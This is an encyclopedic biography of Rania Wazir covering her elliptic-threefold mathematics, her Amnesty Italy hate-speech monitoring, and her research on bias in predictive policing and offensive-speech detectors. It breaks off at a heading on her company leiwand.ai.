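# Rania Wazir: a career from mathematics to data science and trustworthy AI

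## Training in mathematics and the formula for elliptic threefolds

Rania Wazir is a mathematician and data scientist in Vienna. She is co-founder and chief technology officer of leiwand.ai, a company that helps organisations develop and use trustworthy AI, meaning AI whose makers can show that it works as specified and respects people's rights, for example by being fair, transparent and robust. Much of her work concerns bias, a systematic difference in how an AI system treats some people or groups, or in the errors it makes about them, compared with others. Such bias may or may not amount to unlawful discrimination. She is also an Austrian delegate to the European and international committees that write technical standards for AI, in which recognised standards bodies set out agreed terms, methods or requirements for a product or process. In a company profile, *Rania Wazir, PhD*, she says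 she wants to make AI more widely understood, put "scientifically rigorous standards and safeguards" in place, and open the field to people from more varied backgrounds. She began her career in pure mathematics, and a formula from her doctoral work is named after her.

### Education and posts to 2016

Wazir studied mathematics at Stanford University from 1991 to 1995 and graduated with honours and distinction. Her 2022 CV lists an honours thesis in statistics under A. Adhikari. In 1996 she moved to Brown University in Providence, where Michael Rosen advised her master's degree and Joseph Silverman her doctorate. Her field was arithmetic geometry, which uses geometry to study the whole-number and fractional solutions of polynomial equations. She finished her doctorate in May 2001.

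Wazir then did research for six months at Brown's Laboratory for Engineering Man/Machine Systems and worked in algebraic geometry at the University of Turin from September 2002 to April 2005. She left research for industry and joined the card maker Austria Card, where she worked in project management from May 2005 and as product manager for ID from October 2006 to April 2007. Her CV lists no other post until September 2012, when she began teaching mathematics as an adjunct professor at Webster Vienna Private University. She taught there until December 2016 and started freelance work as a data scientist in January 2017.

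### Finding a rank by counting points

The thesis is about elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are fixed numbers and 4A³ + 27B² is not zero, which rules out cusps and self-crossings. Number theorists look for rational solutions, in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. For example, (3, 5) is a solution of y² = x³ − 2, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), another rational solution, and further tangents and chords produce infinitely many more. By the Mordell-Weil theorem, finitely many starting points are always enough to generate every rational point this way. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed, not counting those that lead back to themselves after finitely many steps. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1.

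If A and B are instead polynomials in one parameter T, there is a curve for each value of T, and together the curves form an elliptic surface. With two parameters, the curves sit over the points of a surface S and form a three-dimensional space X, called an elliptic threefold. Each curve is a fibre of X, and S is the base. A rational point on the whole family, called a rational section, is a formula in the parameters that picks one point on almost every fibre. Sections add in the same way as points, with one chosen section serving as zero, and the rank of the family is the number of independent sections.

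Nobody can in general read this rank off the equation, but there is an indirect way to get at it. Fix a prime p and calculate with remainders modulo p, so that every fibre has only finitely many points, usually somewhere near p + 1. Let aₚ(t) be the shortfall on the fibre at T = t, meaning p + 1 minus the actual number of points, and let Aₚ be the average of aₚ(t) over the p possible values of t. In 1997 Koh-ichi Nagao, working from a few computed examples, conjectured that for an elliptic surface over the rational numbers

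(1/X) · Σ (−Aₚ · log p) → rank, as X grows,

where the sum runs over the primes up to X (here just a number). The logarithms of those primes add up to about X, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of −Aₚ. Put differently, a family of rank r should have, on average, r more points per fibre than p + 1.

The family y² = x³ − x + T² can be checked by hand. Its equation can be written as (y − T)(y + T) = x³ − x, where the right-hand side is zero when x is 0, 1 or −1. For an odd prime p, each of these three values allows 2p − 1 pairs (y, T), and each of the other p − 3 values allows p − 1 pairs. Adding one point at infinity for each of the p fibres gives p(p + 3) points, an average of two more per fibre than p + 1. So −Aₚ is 2 at every odd prime, and the conjecture gives rank 2, which the sections (0, T) and (1, T) account for.

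Rosen and Silverman, Wazir's two advisers, published a theorem of this kind for elliptic surfaces in 1998. Instead of Nagao's limit, they used the residue of the series Σ −Aₚ · (log p)/pˢ at s = 1, which measures how strongly the series blows up as s decreases to 1. They proved that this residue equals the rank if a conjecture of John Tate holds. With one further mild assumption, Nagao's original limit also equals the rank.

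Wazir's *Arithmetic on Elliptic Threefolds* extends the residue theorem from surfaces to threefolds. She submitted the article as a preprint in December 2001 and published it in a journal in 2004; the preprint copy now in circulation bears a date in November 2018, which is not when she wrote it. The results had made up the bulk of her thesis. The average Aₚ now runs over the points of the base surface S modulo p, so the divisor is p² instead of p, and on a singular fibre the definition of the shortfall includes a correction for the number of pieces into which the fibre breaks. Over the rational numbers the theorem reads

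residue at s = 1 of Σ −Aₚ(X) · (log p)/pˢ = rank of X.

Wazir proved it over any number field, for families that are not "split", that is, not essentially one fixed curve multiplied by S. Like the result for surfaces, the theorem is conditional on Tate's conjecture, which was unproved when she wrote. Tate's conjecture concerns a function that one builds from point counts at all primes, the L-function of a variety. It predicts that the order of this function's pole at s = 2 is the number of independent divisor classes on the variety. (A divisor is a combination of subspaces of one dimension less: curves in a surface, surfaces in a threefold.)

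The central step of the proof is to count the points of X modulo p in two ways. One count goes fibre by fibre and adds up, which brings in Aₚ. The other treats X as a single object and applies the Lefschetz fixed-point formula, which expresses the number of points through the traces of a symmetry, the Frobenius map, on the cohomology groups of X. Both counts give the same number, so one can solve for Aₚ:

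−Aₚ = b(X)/p − b(S)/p − Tr − 1 + a small error.

Here b(X) and b(S) are the Frobenius traces on the second cohomology of X and S, and Tr is the trace on the extra components of the singular fibres. Taking residues turns the two b terms into the numbers of independent divisor classes on X and on S, and the argument uses Tate's conjecture only in this step. The remaining step is to show that this combination of numbers equals the rank.

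The first cohomology of X contributes terms of order p^(5/2), large enough to obscure the terms of interest. Wazir proved that X and S have the same first cohomology, so these terms cancel. The singular fibres were harder to handle. They lie over a curve in S, and the number of components visible modulo p can change from point to point along it. For example, all three components of a fibre may be visible at about half the points and only one at the rest, for an average of two. Wazir worked through the possible fibre types one at a time and controlled the averages with a version of the Chebotarev density theorem for curves. Her reliance on this version limits her main theorem to threefolds, although the cohomology result and the rank formula hold in every dimension.

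### The Shioda-Tate-Wazir formula

Later mathematicians took up the last ingredient of the proof, which does not depend on Tate's conjecture at all. Hulek and Kloosterman (2008), in *Calculating the Mordell-Weil rank of elliptic threefolds*, state it under the name Shioda-Tate-Wazir as ρ(X) = ρ(S) + f + rank + 1. Solved for the rank, it is

rank = ρ(X) − ρ(S) − f − 1.

X is a smooth elliptic threefold and S is its base surface. The Picard number ρ counts independent divisor classes, which are classes of surfaces in X and of curves in S. The number f counts the irreducible surfaces in X that lie over a curve in S and do not meet the zero section. These surfaces appear where the fibres over an entire curve break into several components. The final 1 counts the zero section.

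Any surface inside X cuts a typical fibre in finitely many points. Adding those points by the rule for the elliptic curve gives a single point on the fibre, and hence a section. Every section arises in this way. The classes that yield only the zero section are those of the zero section itself and of surfaces made up of fibres or pieces of fibres. The rank in the formula is the total number of independent classes minus the number of independent classes of these kinds.

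Tetsuji Shioda had proved the formula for elliptic surfaces, known as the Shioda–Tate formula, and Wazir modeled her proof on his. Two curves on a surface meet in a number of points, so their intersection is an integer, and Shioda's proof relies on the signs of such integers. In a threefold, two surfaces meet in a curve, so Wazir projected the intersection down to S to get a divisor class instead of an integer. She showed that a suitable notion of positive and negative classes is enough for the proof. She also kept track of the number field over which the sections are defined, which is unnecessary over the complex numbers but required for the point-counting theorem.

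A class of threefolds introduced by Chad Schoen makes a good example. A rational elliptic surface is what results from blowing up the plane at nine points; the plane contributes one divisor class and each blow-up another, so its Picard number is 10. Take two general surfaces of this kind, S and S′, whose fibres both depend on one parameter, and let X consist of all pairs of points, one from each surface, with the same parameter value. Over S, the fibres of X are copies of the fibres of S′. The two surfaces supply 10 classes each, but they share the class of a fibre, so ρ(X) = 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. No fibre breaks into pieces, which makes f zero. The formula gives

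19 − 10 − 0 − 1 = 8.

The sections of S′ provide an independent check. They form the rank 8 lattice E₈, as *On Mirror Symmetry Conjecture for Schoen's Calabi-Yau 3 folds* states, and each gives a section of X. Grassi and Weigand (2021), in *Elliptic threefolds with high Mordell-Weil rank*, also count eight generators on a generic Schoen threefold.

### Later use, in geometry and string theory

The formula expresses one number that is hard to calculate in terms of another. Hulek and Kloosterman call it "fundamental" and use it throughout, but they point out that ρ(X) is in general hard to calculate directly. They therefore replace X with a simpler, usually singular, model defined by a single equation in a four-dimensional weighted projective space. The formula lets them translate the rank of X into a piece of the cohomology of this model, which they can compute from the singularities for a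 large class of cases.

The formula is more useful for Calabi-Yau threefolds, because their Picard number equals a Hodge number, h¹·¹, which geometers can often obtain by other means. These threefolds, which include Schoen's examples, have a trivial canonical bundle, and string theorists use them to model hidden dimensions. *On a Lefschetz-type phenomenon for elliptic Calabi-Yaus* (2019) gives both the general formula and a separate version for Calabi-Yau spaces of dimension three and above, and credits Wazir with the extension to a base of any dimension.

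F-theory, a branch of string theory, assigns a six-dimensional theory with gravity to each elliptic Calabi-Yau threefold. The rank of the threefold is the number of independent abelian gauge symmetries in that theory, roughly the number of forces of the same type as electromagnetism that do not come from the singular fibres. Physicists can therefore use threefolds of high rank to test how many such forces a consistent theory of quantum gravity can contain.

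Grassi and Weigand used the formula to find threefolds of rank 10, then the highest known. They started from Schoen's construction but chose two surfaces that each have six cusped fibres, over the same six parameter values. The resulting space has six singular points. Repairing them adds two divisor classes and no new surfaces over curves in the base, so the rank is 21 − 10 − 0 − 1 = 10. The corresponding physical theory has ten abelian gauge factors.

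In *Bounds on the Mordell-Weil rank of elliptic fibrations*, Grassi, Miranda and colleagues (2026) prove that the rank of an elliptic Calabi-Yau threefold is at most 28 when the base is the projective plane and at most 18 over any other base. They cite the Shioda-Tate-Wazir formula as an inequality. Since f is never negative, the rank is at most ρ(X) − ρ(S) − 1, and this weaker form also covers spaces with mild singularities. They then choose a curve C that can move freely in the base and consider the elliptic surface Z lying over it. Independent sections of the threefold stay independent on Z, so the rank of the threefold is at most the rank of Z. By the same inequality, the rank of Z is at most ρ(Z) − 2. A classical formula of Noether shows that ρ(Z) is at most 20 when C is a fibre of a ruled base and at most 30 when C is a line in the plane. The key step therefore applies the formula to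 a surface, the case Shioda had already settled, while Wazir's extension supplies the general statement. With some further assumptions, Grassi and colleagues also obtain a bound of 38 for fourfolds.

*An elliptic Calabi-Yau threefold of Mordell-Weil rank twelve* (Burek, 2026) raised the record again in October 2026. Its example, which grew out of discussions with OpenAI's ChatGPT, is one where every term of the formula contributes. The base is a ruled surface of Picard number 2, blown up at six points, so ρ(S) = 8. Over two curves in the base, the fibres break into three components, two of which miss the zero section, so f = 4. Burek proves the formula again for this threefold and uses it to compute ρ(X) = 8 + 4 + 12 + 1 = 25 from the rank, which was already established by other means. The bound of 18 applies to this base, and whether any threefold has a rank between 13 and 18 remains open.

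## Data science for civil society in Vienna

Wazir began freelancing as a data scientist in 2017 with the goal of "doing AI for good", as she later told a podcast by the data company MOSTLY AI. She wanted to bring data science tools to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and other civil society groups. She came to specialise in social media monitoring and natural language processing (NLP), meaning computer methods for analysing or producing human language. She also did more conventional work, such as optimisation algorithms for the energy sector. With a group of Swiss, French, Italian and German journalists, she studied political discourse on social media, and the results appeared on netzpolitik.org in Germany and in *L'Espresso* in Italy in May 2018. In 2019 she and five co-authors published a German-language handbook of data science.

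### The Vienna Data Science Group and data4good

The Vienna Data Science Group (VDSG) is a non-profit association of data scientists from research and industry. It holds monthly meetings, workshops and hackathons. Wazir has coordinated its data4good initiative since February 2018 and joined its board in January 2019. The initiative matched volunteers with organisations that had no data scientist to work on their problems. Her CV lists contacts with more than 20 NGOs and social enterprises, a hackathon on 27 and 28 April 2019, and talks on the benefits and pitfalls of machine learning.

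Wirtschaftsagentur Wien, the city's business agency, described the obstacles in its *Data4Good Technologie Report* (2020). Data science is expensive, and many NGOs either do not know what it could do for them or fear they are not ready for it. According to the agency, VDSG was the first group in Austria to run hackathons on the theme. Its volunteers produced solutions for the non-profit portal GruenStattGrau, the aid organisation Hilfswerk International and CiveSolutions, a social enterprise that promotes citizen participation. The agency did not report whether the three used them.

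Wazir was also a Vienna ambassador for Women in Data Science, a worldwide conference series that Stanford University coordinates. She helped organise its Vienna conference in October 2020 and one for Central and Eastern Europe in March 2021. During the EUvsVirus hackathon in spring 2020 she led a project in which data4good volunteers used topic modelling, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. They applied it to project descriptions to find teams that could work together.

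### Amnesty Italy's hate barometer

Her best-documented work for an NGO is the "Barometro dell'odio" (hate barometer), in which the Italian section of Amnesty International monitors offensive speech on Facebook and Twitter. The first edition was manual. During the Italian election campaign of early 2018, 600 activists read the feeds of 1,419 candidates for 23 days and reported 787 offensive or discriminatory statements. In Amnesty International Italia's *Barometro dell’odio* (2019), the linguist Federico Faloppa identified two faults in that method. Observers graded messages as offensive, serious or very serious, but could interpret those grades differently, and the working definition of hate speech relied on a few cue words. The reports also can't show what share of the candidates' statements was offensive, because nobody knows how many harmless ones the observers passed over.

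Amnesty tested a new method on Twitter between October 2018 and January 2019, then used it for the European Parliament election. According to leiwand.ai's project page, *Online Hate Barometer*, Wazir led the data science from 2019. Two short biographies date her monitoring for Amnesty from 2018, which would fit the trial. One is from her company, and the other, *Rania Wazir*, is from IMA, an Austrian institute that showed her work in an exhibition project.

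From 15 April to 24 May 2019, her algorithms collected 4.25 million posts, tweets and replies from the feeds of 461 candidates on the eight main lists. About 180 trained activists spent some 2,000 hours rating 100,000 of these items, and a group of experts made a final check. The raters recorded the topic, the tone and any group under attack. The "offensive" category ranged from mild to very serious insult or discrimination, and hate speech was a more severe category.

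Amnesty International Italia reported that 11.5% of the rated items were offensive, discriminatory or hate speech, and that about 1% were hate speech. Politicians and the public differed greatly. Of 21,596 posts by politicians, the raters found 415 offensive, just under 2%, and classed one as hate speech, a call for the "social and cultural clean-up" of a group of Roma. Among users' comments, about 12% were offensive and another 1% were hate speech. The headline figure of more than one item in ten therefore mostly describes the people replying. It also varied a great deal by topic:

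| Topic | Posts by politicians | Offensive posts | Offensive comments by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 1,223 | 21% | 50% |
| Religious minorities | 215 | 40% | 48% |
| Roma | 94 | 40% | 33% |
| Solidarity (aid work and those who do it) | 750 | 10% | 32% |
| Women | 623 | 0% | 37% |
| Europe | 4,614 | 1% | 4% |

The table shows that users were hostile towards women even though no candidate had posted anything offensive about them. The share of offensive items that were hate speech was highest for those aimed at Muslims (19%), followed by migrants and refugees (15.5%) and women (8%).

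Offensive posts by politicians also drew far more attention, averaging 2,467 likes and 473 comments, against 326 likes and 50 comments for neutral or positive posts. These averages do not account for who wrote each post, and the feeds of Matteo Salvini, leader of the League party, made up 51.5% of all posts and comments. The raters found 42% of his posts on refugees offensive. A politician with a huge following who often writes offensively would produce such a gap even if the offence itself attracted nobody. Separating the two effects would require comparing offensive and inoffensive posts by the same person on the same topic.

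Wazir collected, analysed and visualised the data, and Amnesty thanked her for developing the algorithms. Amnesty supplied the volunteers, interpreted the results with linguists, sociologists and lawyers, and drew the political conclusions. Its director, Gianni Rufini, wrote that the results proved beyond reasonable doubt that very many candidates legitimise and encourage violent expressions of hate. The figures support the narrower claim that offensive posts were a small share of what candidates wrote and clustered on a few topics, and that hostile replies were most frequent on some of the same topics. Amnesty also called on the platforms to improve their reporting and removal of abuse, and on governments to pass suitable laws, including criminal penalties where human rights standards allow them.

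### Sampling, disagreement and missing data

Wazir described her method in a signed note to the next edition, Amnesty International Italia's *Barometro dell'odio* (2020), which dealt with sexism. Amnesty drew up a list of public figures and narrowed it to the ten women and ten men who received the most comments in the first two weeks. Between 18 November and 25 December 2019, Wazir's programs gathered about 7,500 of their posts and 4.5 million comments. She then drew a random sample of 1,000 to 4,000 comments for each person.

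Samples of this kind give a little-discussed person far too much weight in the total, so she corrected for it. Her example has one person who receives 500 comments, 20% of them negative, and another who receives 2,000, 10% of them negative. The first accounts for a fifth of all comments and the second for four fifths, so the overall rate is

(1/5) × 20% + (4/5) × 10% = 12%,

and not the 15% that a simple average would give. To estimate the sampling error she used bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the rated comments many times over and seeing how much the result moves. For the share of personal attacks, the margin was under two percentage points at 99% confidence for all but two of the twenty people. For those two, who received the most attacks, it was 5 and 2.5 points.

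Disagreement between raters was harder to deal with. Volunteers received batches of about 75 items, each shown with the post or comment it replied to, where available. Faloppa illustrated the importance of context with replies to a politician's proposed sugar tax that recommended a sugar-free diet, which is insulting only to readers who know what the politician looks like. Three randomly chosen volunteers rated each item. If all three found it harmless, their rating stood. Experts from Amnesty and its partner organisations decided the rest, including items that all three had called offensive, and in the last week the experts rated every item themselves.

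This procedure makes the ratings more consistent and lets experts correct false alarms, but an insult that all three volunteers miss stays in the data as harmless. Any bias the experts share also remains, and the error margins do not include it because bootstrapping measures only sampling variation. Wazir acknowledged that uneven rating was a separate source of error, which cross-checking could reduce. In the podcast she called differences between human labellers "part of the diversity of humans" and argued that developers should document who labelled their data, with what instructions and with what checks.

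The choice of accounts and categories is open to political objection. In *Amnesty International fa campagna elettorale*, Magni (2018) accused Amnesty of tailoring the first edition's categories to incriminate one political side. That edition predates Wazir's documented role. The charge applies less to the later method, because in 2019 the raters also recorded attacks on people outside the listed groups. These attacks were the largest class, making up 6.8% of all items, compared with 4.6% for attacks on migrants and refugees. Still, Amnesty chose which topics to single out, and its results describe replies to prominent people, not Italian social media as a whole.

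Comparisons over time have the same problem, because each edition covers different pages and profiles, and part of any rise or fall may come from the selection. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), for which Wazir later tested systems that detect offensive speech, wrote in its summary of the barometer's 2024 edition that problematic content rose to 15.3% in 2023 after holding at around 10% since 2019. But the edition on sexism had already found 14% among more than 42,000 items. Cronache di ordinario razzismo's *Amnesty International Italia lancia il Barometro dell'odio 2021* (2021) reported that the 2021 edition, on the pandemic, covered 38 pages and profiles of politicians, news outlets, trade unionists and welfare bodies.

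Keywords played a smaller part than in 2018, because people now judged whole messages. Wazir's programs used keywords only to find tweets that mentioned a public figure without replying to that person. They searched for the person's first name and surname, which misses nicknames and misspellings. Facebook did not allow such a search.

Both platforms also limited what outsiders could download. Twitter's standard search did not guarantee every matching tweet, and Facebook released at most 24,000 comments per post. Wazir considered these gaps harmless because she sampled at random. That is right if the missing comments resemble the rest, but if a platform withholds or deletes the worst ones more often, a random sample will make the comments look milder than they were. The Facebook limit, at least, affects few posts. The three most commented posts in the 2019 campaign had 28,987, 26,511 and 23,536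 comments, so only the first two exceeded it.

Random sampling and triple rating both depend on access to posts, which has since become much harder to get. Another Italian monitoring project, Vox – Osservatorio Italiano sui Diritti's *Mappa dell'Intolleranza* (2026), relied on a data firm, The Fool, to extract its material. Its organisers state that without the firm, the increasingly restrictive policies of X (formerly Twitter) would have prevented the study.

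### Election monitoring and free speech

Wazir led a similar project in Austria for the parliamentary election of September 2019. She worked with wahlbeobachtung.org, an independent non-profit organisation that has campaigned for electoral reform since 2013, to examine how political actors' social media activity affected the campaign. That autumn she discussed the work on a public panel with Armin Rabitsch of wahlbeobachtung.org, Martina Chichi of Amnesty Italy and Maximilian Schubert of the Austrian internet providers' association.

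The announcement, VDSG's *DS Salon Vol. 3*, put privacy, free speech and abuse by undemocratic regimes on the agenda as arguments against monitoring. Wazir's approach to privacy in the Amnesty project was to discard the names of ordinary Twitter users at once and replace their ID numbers with a hash, a string of characters computed from the number. Facebook supplied no names or IDs for ordinary commenters. She also promised to delete raw data with unhashed message IDs within a week of the project's end. These measures protect the people in her files but cannot prevent a government from using the same collection methods to find its critics, so the danger of abuse depends on who does the monitoring and under what law.

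In 2021 Wazir returned to the subject in *AI and freedom of expression in political competition and elections*, a policy paper for an Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) initiative on AI and free speech. She wrote it with Rabitsch and Thomas Treml, who had worked with her on sentiment analysis of the Amnesty data.

### Why she turned to trustworthy AI

By then the "data for good" label had critics. *Doing Data Science for Social Good, Responsibly* (2021) said that some projects with the label had invaded the privacy of marginalised groups, and cited a 2018 talk in which the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the term is imprecise. Wazir's own doubts, which she explained in the podcast, were about evidence. The podcast is an undated conversation with Alexandra Ebert of MOSTLY AI, probably from 2023, since Wazir spoke of six or seven years in data science and of an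 EU AI law still under negotiation.

Wazir said that she and her colleagues were trying to do good but "don't have a way of measuring or deciding if our product even works". They also could not tell whether its effects were good, she said, quoting the proverb about the road to hell. The barometer shows how different these two questions are. Wazir could put an error margin on the share of comments that attacked a public figure, but Amnesty could not learn from that margin whether publishing the result made anyone write differently.

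Wazir changed direction gradually. She joined the Austrian standards committee on AI in March 2019, a month before the European election monitoring began, and continued to work for Amnesty for years afterwards. She told Ebert she was looking for best practices and standards that would let a developer say of an AI product that "it actually works according to some specification".

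## Research on biased algorithms and the founding of leiwand.ai

In 2021 Wazir led a consortium of data scientists, social scientists and lawyers that built algorithms for FRA and tested them for bias. The agency wanted technical evidence on how bias arises and when it can lead to discrimination, and it published the findings in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). According to leiwand.ai's article on the study, also called *Bias in Algorithms*, the participants included Lena Müller-Kress of the Vienna consultancy winnovation and Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna. The consortium examined predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen, and the automatic detection of offensive speech. It had to build its own systems because vendors keep most such systems secret.

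### Feedback loops in predictive policing

A predictive policing system learns from crime records, and police patrols produce some of those records. When the algorithm forecasts crime in a district, the police send more patrols there, and the patrols notice crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Those crimes are added to the records the algorithm uses for its next forecast. This feedback loop is called a runaway loop when the forecasts become extreme.

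Suppose districts A and B each have 100 crimes a month. Police would record half of a district's crimes if it got all the patrols, and proportionally fewer if it got only a share of them. For historical reasons A gets 60% of the patrols and B gets 40%, so the police record 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. If they allocate patrols in proportion to these records, the split stays at 60 to 40 and nobody learns that the districts have equal crime. If the algorithm also exaggerates the difference by adding ten percentage points to A's share each month, A has all the patrols after four months and B's crimes vanish from the records. Crime reports from the public reduce the imbalance. If residents of each district report another 20 crimes, the first month's totals are 50 and 40, and A's share under the proportional rule falls to about 56%.

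The consortium generated artificial crime data for a fictitious city so that it could set the true crime rate, which no police force knows. It also set the share of crimes that people report, the chance that a patrol notices a crime and the initial distribution of patrols. Some values came from real statistics, such as a reporting rate of 20% from German and Spanish victim surveys.

The first simulation had two districts. In one test they had equal crime, but the first started with 20% of the patrols and the second with 80%. When the police followed the recorded crime rates, that split never changed. When they followed naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method, every patrol ended up in the second district after about 40 weeks. When the districts started with equal patrols, naive Bayes still sent every patrol to a single district, the first in five runs and the second in the other five,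 because it amplified random variation. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

Machine learning sped up the loops but was not their only cause. If one district had more crime and few people reported it, even the simple rule produced a runaway loop. When two districts had almost the same amount of crime but people in one reported it more than twice as often, the district with less crime could receive most of the patrols. The same could happen if nobody reported crime and one district's crimes were easier to see, as street violence is easier to see than fraud.

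For the second simulation, the consortium used a model published in 2011 by a team that included a co-founder of PredPol, a vendor of predictive policing software. The model treats crimes like earthquakes, with each one raising the forecast for the area around it. The city had 25 areas, and the five with the highest forecasts received five times as many police as the others. In one experiment, crime was equal everywhere, but the old records showed more of it in five areas. After a simulated year, the forecasts for those five had risen and the rest had fallen. Even when the initial records matched the true rates, which the consortium took from car thefts in Berlin in 2019, the loop still led the model to overestimate crime in the top areas.

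The consortium then tested remedies. Higher reporting rates help because reports do not depend on where the patrols are. Regularisation puts a mathematical limit on extreme forecasts, but the forecasts stop being useful if the limit is too strict. Downsampling gives less weight to crimes that patrols record in places they visit often. FRA reports some success with regularisation but little with correcting the historical data alone, and considers a combination most promising.

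These loops arose in a fully automated model, but real police officers can question a forecast before acting on it. The simulated districts also had no residents, so the results show how patrols can gather in the wrong places but not which ethnic groups would suffer from it. FRA expects similar loops outside policing. A bank, for example, only learns whether the people it lends to repay, so it never discovers which of its refusals were mistakes.

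### Which words count as offensive

For the second case, the consortium trained nine detectors of offensive speech, three each for English, German and Italian. The simplest kind uses which words occur but not their order. The next uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings are close together. The most advanced adapts BERT, a pre-trained language model that also takes neighbouring words into account.

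The English training data were about 92,000 tweets, labelled as offensive or not by people recruited online. The German data were about 42,000 tweets from two collections. For Italian, the consortium used posts from Amnesty Italy's hate barometer, which Wazir had helped to collect. The consortium then wrote test sentences such as "I am […]", "I love all […]" and "I hate all […]" and filled the gap with the names of different groups. Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, any difference in the result came from the group's name. The nine detectors made more than 110,000 predictions.

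In English, the detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 60% of the harmless sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with terms for Jews. They missed only about 11% to 20% of the offensive sentences about these three groups. For most other groups, they rarely flagged harmless sentences but missed about half of the offensive ones.

"Refugee" caused the most false alarms in German, while in Italian the detectors flagged between 66% and 85% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians. The next table gives the average probability that the three detectors in each language assigned to a plain statement of religion or ethnicity being offensive.

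| "I am …" | English | German (masculine / feminine) | Italian (masculine / feminine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% / 18% | 30% / 30% |
| Christian | 5% | 21% / 18% | 34% / 43% |
| Jewish | 33% | 18% / 19% | 67% / 47% |
| Muslim | 72% | 23% / 21% | 78% / 90% |

These averages hide large disagreements between detectors. For "I am Jewish", two of the English detectors gave probabilities of 5% and 9%, while the third, the language model, gave 86%.

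The consortium used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. The English language model rated "I am a lesbian" as 95% likely to be offensive, almost entirely because of the word "lesbian". Adding a single word could also make abuse look harmless. The detector gave "Kill all Europeans" a probability of 73%, but adding "Love" at the end lowered it to 45%, below the usual threshold of 50%.

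Some of this bias came from the training posts, in which words such as "Muslim" appear often in abuse. The simplest detectors learned only from those posts. The others also had pre-trained parts, which corrected some errors and introduced new ones. Word embeddings, for instance, increased false alarms for "Jew" in English. In German and Italian, the detectors with word embeddings raised more false alarms for masculine terms, and those with language models raised more for feminine ones.

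The detectors also flagged harmless English posts more often when the posts were likely to be in African American English. They flagged between 5.1% and 6.2% of the posts most likely to be in this dialect, compared with between 3.3% and 3.8% of those least likely to be. The consortium estimated these likelihoods with a tool that is unreliable on short texts, and nobody knew the writers' ethnic origin, so the results may indicate racial bias but don't measure it.

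The test sentences were invented, and the detectors were less accurate on them than on real posts. In English, accuracy fell from about 93% to between 70% and 76%. Findings from the German detector with word embeddings deserve little weight, since it was right only 48% of the time on real posts and its results changed considerably when the team retrained it. The method also finds bias only against groups included in the test.

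What counts as a fair detector is also open to dispute. If people abuse Muslims more often than Buddhists, a detector that ignores the difference may miss more abuse. A high rate of false alarms can be acceptable if trained people check every flagged post, but it does much more harm if a platform deletes posts automatically. FRA concluded that such systems may be unfit for some tasks, including the fully automatic detection of hate speech.

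### Removing bias or hiding it

Developers have since replaced the language models in the study with far more capable ones. Wazir doubts that anyone can easily correct these for bias. In her interview with MOSTLY AI, she said that nobody has a clear idea of what data went into them or what happens inside them, and that chatbots go through a further layer of training. The methods for finding bias were developed for simpler models. A developer who detects one kind of bias can fine-tune the system against it, but, she said, "maybe all you've done is just hidden the bias".

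Her precedent is "Lipstick on a Pig", a 2019 paper by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg on word embeddings. Researchers had found that embeddings completed analogies in a sexist way, pairing men with computer programmers and women with homemakers, and had proposed mathematical corrections. Gonen and Goldberg found that the corrections mostly hid the bias. Afterwards, the word "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he", so the analogy test no longer detects the bias, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and other jobs that people associate with women. A program that uses the embeddings can still learn the stereotype from these associations.

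Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in chatbots. Their paper, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, examined eight models that developers had trained to follow human values. Such models can do well on tests that ask about prejudice directly, but when the researchers had them match words to social groups, the models showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The study supports Wazir's concern, but all eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't establish how today's models behave.

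Wazir asked a chatbot to complete "Daniel is to secretary as Sue is to what?", and it replied that Dan is to executive as Sue is to secretary. She said it is a little unfair to call such a system sexist, because people wrote the data and "we are biased".

### fAIr by design

If a repair can hide a fault, developers have good reason to deal with fairness earlier. The research project fAIr by design had this aim. The Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG) supported it from April 2021 to March 2024, with Wazir as technical lead. FFG's project description, *fAIr by design*, lists eight partners: winnovation as coordinator, Wazir's own one-person firm, the University of Vienna, the Technical University of Vienna (TU Wien), the Cultural Broadcasting Archive, the medical start-up rotable, the audit software company Intact and Speedinvest Heroes Consulting. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that the project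 had four use cases, including work on health, transport and public radio. FFG's description, which dates from the planning stage, gives five.

Wazir does not believe that one definition of fairness can work for every system. In the interview she pointed out that people have different ideas of what is fair. The project therefore asked each team to choose a definition for its own case, write it down with the reasons, and test the system against it. She considers disclosure necessary for fairness but not sufficient, since a developer can disclose that the data is biased and do nothing about it.

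The main tool was the assurance case, a method from safety engineering. In *Integrating Fairness in AI Development* (2024), Reisinger and Wazir describe how the project used it with three development teams. A team starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower claims that it can check, and attaches evidence to each. For a hypothetical job recommendation system, the broad claim might be that it treats women and men fairly. A narrower claim might be that it shows senior posts to equally qualified women and men at rates within two percentage points of each other. The evidence would be a test on applicants' data, and the team would decide in advance what to change if the gap were larger.

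The work continues through every stage of development. At the start, the team establishes what the system is for, who will use it and whom it will affect. Wazir said it is "amazing how many people" begin without asking these questions. The team then examines the data, compares possible models, chooses fairness measures and thresholds, and names someone to run each test. It keeps monitoring the system after launch, because the system's surroundings and people's idea of fairness can change. Throughout, a "challenger", who need not be a technical expert, looks for unclear points that could lead to unfairness.

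Critics could object that a company can choose whichever definition its product already meets. Publishing the definition lets outsiders check whether the company kept to it, but doesn't ensure that the definition is a good one. The challengers, the people affected and the project's lawyers are meant to catch a self-serving choice, and anti-discrimination law limits what a company may choose. It is unclear how well this works in practice. Reisinger and Wazir draw practical lessons from the three teams but give no measurements of fairness before and after. They also acknowledge that the project never worked with a large, established organisation.

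### leiwand.ai

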